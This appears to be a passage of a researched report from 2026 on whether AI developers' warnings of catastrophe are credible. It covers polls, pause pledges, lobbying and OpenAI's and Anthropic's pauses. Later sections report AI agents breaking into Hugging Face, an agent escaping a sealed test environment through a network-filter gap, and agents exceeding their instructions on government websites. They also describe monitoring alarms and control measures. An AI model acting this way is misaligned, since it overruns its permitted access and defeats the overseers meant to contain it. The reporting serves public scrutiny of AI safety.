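Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. Politico commissioned an online poll of 2,064 adults, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) described polling by the Associated Press and the research group NORC. The online magazine The Argument had asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction that spring, according to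 Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Poll | Date (2026) | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
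| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Politico | 13–15 September | Whether AI leaders believe their own warnings | About half say they do, 26% say the warnings are marketing |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |

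The first three rows all concern the end of humanity, but their results differ widely. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be very concerned and still say it isn't likely, so Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned doesn't mean that 73% expect extinction. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that answers also depended on the wording. Where people could choose a middle answer, many did, and only 9% chose the positive one. In every survey, though, negative views outnumbered positive ones.

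Belief in the danger doesn't seem to depend on trust in the people who warn of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% of Americans were in both groups. In Politico's figures, about 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only about half thought AI leaders meant their warnings, so at least an eighth of Americans saw that risk without being convinced that the warnings were sincere.

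People can also think someone is sincere without trusting them. About half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, yet only 24% had even some trust in those leaders. The two figures come from different polls, so the gap is only approximate. Someone who believes that a company expects a disaster, and sees it carry on, has good reason to distrust it. Politico's pollsters also asked people what they would do if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that 62% said they would stop and hope that other laboratories did the same, whereas developers who say they see such signs have continued.

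A warning that convinces people AI is dangerous can also hurt the developer's reputation, because the more dangerous they think AI is, the worse they may think of anyone who builds it.

Still, the public attributes good aims to AI companies as well as bad ones. In a poll on 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what the companies were trying to encourage people to use AI for. Replacing human workers and giving themselves more power were each chosen by 78%, and scientific and medical advances by 71%. Developers have forecast all of these themselves except the gain in power, so many people may just have believed them.

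### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

Pollsters who repeat a question can at least show whether opinion changed after a forecast. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% |
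| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Almost all of the increase came in the eight months after the launch of ChatGPT, a period that also included the extinction statement, so the figures don't show how much was due to people using a chatbot and how much to hearing its makers talk about extinction. The figure hardly changed over the next three years, during which Amodei forecast the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and wrote 20,000 words on what might go wrong. But the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the following 20 years did rise, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% by June 2026. Developers' forecasts may have contributed, but so may layoffs that employers blamed on AI, or people's own experience of the technology.

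Trust in companies was as steady as concern. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% said not too much or none, the same share as in August 2024. The best-known jobs forecast and the January essay both came out between those surveys, and there is no sign that they gained or lost the industry any credit for honesty. However, confidence was already so low that it had little room to fall, and the question covers companies that use AI as well as the few that develop it.

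Other surveys found larger changes in opinion. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults told Bentley University and Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Gallup (2026) noted that attitudes had improved over the previous two years and that young adults' views had since worsened the most. If developers' warnings caused this decline, they should have worsened attitudes in the two earlier years as well.

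Averages can also hide people changing their minds in opposite directions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% from late 2024 to August 2026, while it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both parties heard the same warnings from the same executives, so the change in president seems a more likely cause of these shifts than the warnings. The parties still differed in October, when about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

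Fear of AI hasn't made it a priority for many voters. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain calculated that a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't put it in their top two. Perhaps they don't hold the belief strongly, or perhaps they think no politician can do anything about the risk.

### Would someone else be more convincing?

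Engagious, a research firm looking for persuasive arguments for AI safety rules, came closest to testing whether developers are persuasive messengers. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to scripts. In late July, participants heard the argument that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

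In a second round in August, Engagious left out the three executives and described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. People in groups that had previously dismissed catastrophe as fearmongering now found it plausible. Participants in the first round had supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

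This fits Amodei's view that officials ignored forecasts until a model demonstrated the danger. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and it compared small groups without randomly assigning people to scripts. Because it replaced a speaker with an event, the comparison also doesn't show whether a different speaker would have done better.

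A proper experiment would show thousands of people the same paragraph about the danger, attributing it at random to Amodei, a university professor, a general, a trade union leader or nobody. It would then ask them separately about the danger and about the speaker. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI warnings that varies the speaker. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines, and Menon and Zhang varied the date in their forecast, but neither pair varied who was speaking.

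### The softer jobs forecasts of 2026

Altman had previously said that AI would wipe out entire categories of job, but in May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse". He had thought that AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said his intuitions had been "just off", CTV News reported. According to Axios, he thought his forecasts about the technology had been right, but said he and his executives had been "pretty wrong" about its effect on white-collar work.

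Amodei changed his position less. According to CTV News, he now predicted that even if AI automated 90% of jobs, people would do the other 10% and become vastly more productive. He also said that falling costs could create new demand for workers, Axios reported. But he had made much the same argument in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", seven months before his famous jobs forecast. He also wrote there that in the long run AI would become too good and too cheap for the argument to hold.

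His argument is also compatible with very large job losses. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, each worker can handle ten times as much, so employment holds up only if customers buy ten times as much. Even then, firms could stop hiring juniors if the remaining tenth consists of decisions they give to experienced staff. Amodei seems to have come to think it more likely that demand will grow enough. In January he would have "bet pretty strongly" against the labour market adapting as it had before, and by May he was describing how it might. He doesn't withdraw the figure of one half or the deadline of 2030 in either report.

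The obvious innocent explanation for Altman's and Amodei's retreats is that the evidence had changed. The European Central Bank and most other economic institutions said AI had so far affected employment only slightly. This explains Altman's retreat fairly well, since he had expected visible job losses by 2026. It explains Amodei's less well, because he had already agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet, and four more months without large effects are weak evidence about a forecast that runs to 2030.

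Many reporters noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios advised readers to consider when executives make their predictions as well as what they predict. But investors may not want a milder forecast, since the original one made the software sound more valuable. They would prefer the milder one mainly if they feared that angry voters would demand taxes, bans or lawsuits.

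Public hostility may therefore explain more than the share sales do, or explain why the share sales mattered. Most Americans already thought that AI companies wanted to replace workers, and a developer that keeps predicting mass unemployment confirms that belief. Hostility would explain why Amodei became gentler about jobs in the spring and more alarming about catastrophe in September, shortly before Anthropic's sale. Forecasts of unemployment make people fear for their livelihoods, but most of them want AI development to slow down. An executive who was only trying to calm investors would probably have softened both warnings. The pattern also fits an honest person who had seen little damage to employment and then watched AI agents break into other companies' computers.

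Some people explain the original forecasts and the retreat in the same way. In March, Dowling attributed executives' frightening forecasts to fundraising and ego. Axios later quoted part of that remark when reporting that the executives had stopped. The remark could be right both times, because the audience had changed from private investors to the general public. But if fundraising and ego explain frightening forecasts and reassuring ones equally well, neither kind of forecast is evidence for that explanation.

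Amodei's later forecasts could help show why he stopped predicting mass unemployment. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the company is no longer under pressure to make a good impression ahead of the share sale. If he resumed those predictions without new evidence from the labour market, it would look as if he had held back because of the sale.

### Crying wolf

Altman's admission is the closest any head of an AI developer has come to announcing a false alarm, and it could create a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to later warnings because earlier ones seemed false. The best evidence on this effect comes from American tornado warnings. About three-quarters of them are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area during the warning.

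*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But residents' own estimates of how many warnings were false were unrelated to the actual number, so it is unclear how the false alarms influenced them.

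Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect on how people respond to warnings. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 that prompted evacuations there but came ashore in North Carolina. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people said they would leave next time.

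In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's response to warnings. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. They trusted the advice less when it had given many false alarms, but a modest reduction in false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed it. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than that reduction did.

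A cry-wolf effect probably exists, but it is smaller and less reliable than the fable suggests. It may be weaker still for catastrophe forecasts, because most of them never expire, unlike tornado warnings, which expire within the hour, so nobody can count the false alarms. In other ways AI developers are more vulnerable than National Weather Service forecasters, who have nothing to sell and are regularly right. Sheltering in a basement for half an hour is also much easier than slowing down an industry, so people may need more confidence in a warning about AI before they act on it.

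No one knows whether a mistaken forecast about jobs makes people doubt a forecast about extinction, or whether Altman's mistakes make people doubt Amodei. In the September polls, four months after Altman's admission, about half of Americans still thought that AI leaders believed their warnings of catastrophe. Their credibility had therefore not collapsed completely, but it may have declined. No earlier poll included the same question, and the July break-ins had given people a new reason to take the warnings seriously, which could have offset a loss of credibility.

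## Do developers who forecast more danger act more cautiously?

Developers who warn that AI could destroy humanity have kept building it, but that doesn't make their warnings empty. A company can keep building AI and still take more care than its rivals, or more than it took before the warning. Outsiders can make both comparisons, though not very precisely.

### Ranking companies by words and by conduct

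The broadest measure of conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and preparation for existential danger. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives xAI's score as 0.65.

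The leaders of the three Chinese companies in the index have said too little in public about catastrophe to rank. The other six companies are ranked by the strength of their forecasts. Anthropic is first, because Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 25% and has written the most about it. xAI is second, because Musk puts the chance at up to 20%. OpenAI is third, because Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence but gives no number. Google DeepMind is fourth, because Hassabis signed the extinction statement and Pichai called the risk "pretty high" while remaining optimistic. Meta is fifth, because Zuckerberg once dismissed Musk's fears as hysterical. Mistral is last, because the index's reviewers found that its leaders play down the danger and sometimes dismiss it.

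| Company | Rank by forecasts | Place in the index (of nine) | Rank by conduct (of these six) | Squared difference between ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n companies whose squared differences add up to D, it equals 1 − 6D/(n³ − n). Here D is 12 and n is 6, so the correlation is

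1 − 72/210 = 0.66

The companies that forecast more danger tend to get better grades, but six companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion. If forecasts and grades were unrelated, agreement at least this close would still occur in 63 of the 720 possible orders, or about 9% of the time.

The result also depends heavily on how Musk is ranked. Counting him as the gloomiest forecaster, ahead of Amodei, lowers the correlation to 0.43. Treating his remarks as mostly personal and placing xAI fourth raises it to 0.94. Without xAI the two rankings match exactly, but there is no good reason to leave out the one company that doesn't fit the pattern. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

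A more basic problem is that the index partly measures what companies say rather than what they do. The reviewers criticized Mistral's leaders for dismissing the danger, so the same statements can lower the company's rank on both forecasting danger and acting cautiously. One of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Reviewers who share a company's fears may give it some credit for having them. A company also scores higher if it publishes a long safety framework, whether or not the framework would restrict what it does.

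*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a narrower test. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies promised the White House that they would test their models and protect them from theft, among other things. The researchers turned the promises into 30 indicators, each copied word for word from the text, and gave a company a point for each one that public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

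This method relies less on the graders' opinions, and it puts OpenAI ahead of the company with the gloomier forecasts. But Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies disclosed. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose how would have scored zero. Neither xAI nor Mistral had made the commitments, so the study can't show whether xAI is really an exception.

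### Lobbying

A company's position on a bill that may pass is better evidence of its caution than a safety document. The first serious test was SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have made the developers of the largest models write safety plans and let the state sue them if they caused a catastrophe without taking reasonable care. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred, got most of them, and then told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said California should probably pass it.

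The two leaders with the highest public estimates of the risk of disaster took one side on this bill, and three companies with vaguer forecasts took the other. Musk did better on this test than xAI did in the index, but supporting the bill took him only one social media post, while building a safety team requires paying staff for years.

Lobbying totals are less informative, because federal disclosure forms don't show whether a company wanted a rule strengthened or blocked. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, but the gap mostly reflects Meta's size and its many other disputes with Congress. Campaign money is easier to interpret. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes state regulation of AI. Brockman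 gave as an individual. Meta set up political funds with similar aims. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

The index's reviewers advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic, to bring their policy positions into line with their stated commitments to safety. The lobbying record is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's warnings go with different conduct, though it doesn't refute the charge of regulatory capture.

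### What a correlation would leave out

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that forecasting danger makes a company careful. Amodei was already worried about superintelligence in 2013, and that worry could have led him both to write essays and to hire safety researchers, in which case he would have hired the researchers even if he had never published the essays. A public forecast might also put pressure on a company, because employees and journalists can quote it back at the company, but a comparison of six companies can't separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the founders' beliefs. Musk's case suggests that those beliefs aren't enough by themselves to make a company careful.

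Ranking companies against one another also doesn't show whether any of them is careful enough. Preparation for existential danger was the industry's weakest area. No company got more than a C−, and the reviewers called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". A company that puts the chance of disaster at 25% has reason to take far greater precautions than one that puts it at 1%. Anthropic could therefore be the most careful developer and still fall furthest short of the precautions its own forecasts justify.

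A developer that is careful about one danger also may not be careful about others. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work in particular, although the company had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

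Following one company over time partly avoids the problem of the founders' beliefs, since the founders stay roughly the same while the promises change. On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control such AI. It also promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

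The promise was smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be only 2% of the total if that total grew tenfold. OpenAI's announcement also left unclear whether the team would get the full share each year or, for example, a quarter of it in each of the four years.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team's share of computing power had never come close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The four years had not run out, so OpenAI could in principle have made up the difference later, but the team meant to use the chips was gone.

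This is the clearest case of a company following a strong warning with a specific promise that it didn't keep. OpenAI never reported how much computing power the team received, so the public found out only because employees left and talked.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original safety framework, the September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate for their dangerous abilities, whatever its competitors were doing. The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

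Anthropic replaced the pledge with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. The revision loosened Anthropic's strictest promise about a month after its leader published "The Adolescence of Technology", the fullest warning any developer's leader has written.

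Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That is a harsh reading of conditions that depend on what rivals do, but a company that expects its rivals to be reckless also expects to be free to relax its own requirements.

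The revision has some merit. A promise that a company would break under pressure misleads anyone who relies on it, and Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which outsiders can criticise. In April, two months after the change, it held back Claude Mythos Preview without the old pledge forcing it to. But the old pledge would have mattered most when keeping it hurt the company, and Anthropic removed it before that happened. The $20 million for candidates who favour safety rules came in the same month as the revision. The two decisions are consistent if the company's leaders believe that restraint works only when it binds everyone, but also if they simply prefer rules that burden their rivals as much as themselves.

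### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's leader gives no probability of disaster, but in 2026 the company interrupted its own work more than you would expect from its forecasts. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored this work gradually under tighter controls.

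OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". For hacking, Critical means roughly that the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule this out for a forthcoming model, Astra, and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework also allows OpenAI's leaders to reject the advice of its internal safety group, so they could have tried to continue without slowing down.

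OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring systems inspected the models' internal activity and actions, and staff were expected to stop the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. The monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. This differs from the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, which was for research on controlling superintelligence. The monitoring guards current models instead, but it was already in operation when OpenAI described it.

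OpenAI paused training for the second time on 25 September, after an agent looking for information in a supposedly sealed test environment found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot outside. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached a human team three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

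OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement, but didn't make this public until 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It had cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI may have had good reason to be confident on 1 October, but outsiders had not run out of weaknesses to find. On 22 October, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that they had found several new ones in OpenAI's internal systems.

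The pauses were real but short, adding up to about three weeks apart from the work that stayed on hold longer. ChatGPT kept running throughout. Astra was on sale by 11 September, within five weeks of OpenAI's statement that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. Altman said in August that models due soon would still arrive on time and that the delay would affect later ones (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

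It is hard to say how much the pauses cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", and it paused at a bad time commercially. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, and investors were complaining that Anthropic was growing faster. An insincere company would have had reason not to slow down then. But Liu also reported the suspicion that a company could describe a failed training run as a safety pause without outsiders being able to tell. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If chips set aside for training can serve customers instead, a pause during a shortage costs less.

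OpenAI's behaviour does not fit well with the idea that developers who forecast more danger act more cautiously. Altman had warned of extinction for years, but none of those warnings stopped a training run. OpenAI stopped one because of an actual break-in and a rule it had written before it knew which model would trigger it.

### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic also responded to break-ins of its own. It moved about 150 engineers from its products to safety and reliability, froze the setup of some training environments and paused non-essential training, Beijing Business Today reported. It had been more guarded in public about a general pause, which it backed in June 2026 on condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who writes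 about algorithms, didn't believe this was a genuine call to slow down, and told Scientific American that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". OpenAI's position that month was that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

By September both companies were under pressure from their own staff. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and Hubinger, who still worked there, had publicly supported him. Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rivals at a company meeting. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and how fast AI was now helping to build better AI. He didn't cite Coxon as a reason, so Coxon's influence on the essay is a guess based on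 the timing.

In the essay, Amodei explains that pacing means giving companies time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have. It doesn't mean halting training, and the essay doesn't announce that Anthropic would slow down, though readers could easily take it that way. Amodei proposes three steps, and Anthropic can carry out only part of the first.

| Proposal | Who has to act | State in early December 2026 |
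|---|---|---|
| Put outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Begun in October, with a first assessment in November |
| Put outside evaluators inside other leading companies | Rivals, or governments that compel them | Companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on speed among democracies | Rivals and governments | Legislation in Congress had largely stalled |
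| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States, its allies and China | Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to share information about dangers |

The step that binds Anthropic lets outsiders see whether it slows down, but doesn't require it to. That is still useful, because rivals won't trust an agreement to slow down unless they can check it, and Anthropic took this step first. A week later it announced that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on expanding this kind of evaluation. For Anthropic, that minimum averages $200 million a year. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, and at that rate $200 million is less than 0.5% of its annual revenue.

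Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. The team had six members, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 5 November, METR published the team's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down.

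Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers go faster. This is a sensible reason in a race, and someone who wants AI development to slow down should welcome it. But removing the evidence also leaves the public relying on the evaluators' word. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to point out where they depended on missing evidence, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

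In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had answered with a flat no in September, before the work began. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people in the industry. Gyges argues that a financial auditor in that position would have to withdraw, and that METR has too few people and only powers that Anthropic can take back. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors work for the state. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent, but Anthropic can end it at any time.

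The evaluators can't order anyone to stop, but Anthropic did carry out its promise. Within eight weeks of the essay, outsiders were working in its offices and had published a report. With superalignment, by contrast, there was still no public record after ten months of what the team had received. This is partly because the promises were different, since letting six people in is much easier than giving up a fifth of a company's chips.

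*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five elements for a federal law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider system for pacing development. Amodei also opposed using the law to block stricter state rules or to protect companies that comply with it from being sued. A company seeking only comfortable rules would normally want both protections.

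All five elements are requests to Congress. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time, so it could still abandon them. Congress may soon consider the requests. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist it. If a bill with a speed limit gets close to passing, Anthropic's lobbyists will either help it or try to soften it, and disclosure forms and leaked drafts should show which.

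### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Anthropic may believe its own warnings and still build AI, because other companies would go on building it if Anthropic stopped. Many people conclude that developers can't believe their warnings, reasoning that someone who thought a factory had a one in four chance of destroying the city would close it, but closing the factory would remove the danger.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if Anthropic continues and 30% if it closes and leaves AI development to less careful rivals. Anthropic should then continue, even though 25% is a terrible risk. If closing would instead lower the chance to 20%, because the race would have one fewer leading company, it should stop. Amodei's forecast of 25% is the same in both cases, so his belief that AI is dangerous doesn't determine whether he should stop, and his decision to continue isn't evidence that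 he is lying about the danger. To justify continuing, he must also believe that Anthropic's presence reduces the risk, and he has a strong interest in believing that.

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because employees and customers want them. The evidence for it is mixed. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in it. Rivals have clearly copied some practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first one. But companies can also copy one another in weakening their commitments, as the changes to their pledges to pause suggest, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

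Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the best practices are inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can lead by example without having the best model, although less effectively. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and keep part of its good influence. Amodei replies, in effect, that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does, but says that at other times it doesn't.

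The argument about rivals is also a better reason not to stop permanently than not to pause. A developer with a five-month lead can spend four months on safety and still be first. If it spends none of that time on safety, fear of losing the lead can't be the whole explanation. In practice, a company doesn't know exactly how far ahead it is, and if AI is speeding up AI research, a month's delay now may set it back by more than a month later. Anthropic and OpenAI are also so close that neither may have a five-month lead. But the version of the pledge that Anthropic adopted in February follows roughly the same logic of using a lead for safety, since it provides for a delay when the company is ahead and the danger is significant.

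Sacks has a point in asking why companies need the government's permission to slow down, at least for short slowdowns. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in three months without a new law and stayed in business. When Condon reported the second pause, President Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was evidently not waiting for his encouragement. The usual reply is that a company slowing down alone loses business to its rivals, but this applies better to long slowdowns. Any agreement to stop together also raises problems under competition law. No leading developer has tried a long pause alone, so the size of the loss is unknown.

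Sacks's argument has its own weakness. He points out that companies could slow down, but he doesn't recommend it because he thinks the danger is exaggerated. Someone who takes the 25% seriously can agree that companies are free to slow down and conclude that they should do so more, and that the government should make the rest of the industry do the same.

Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that AI can be built safely. On safety, he adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the closest he comes to a pledge to stop in either essay. It is consistent with his argument about rivals, because there is little point in a careful company building AI first if nobody can build it safely. But he gives his forecasts as probabilities,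 and here he treats safety as either possible or impossible. He does not say what probability or test result would be reason to stop.

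## What does the law do with a developer's forecasts?

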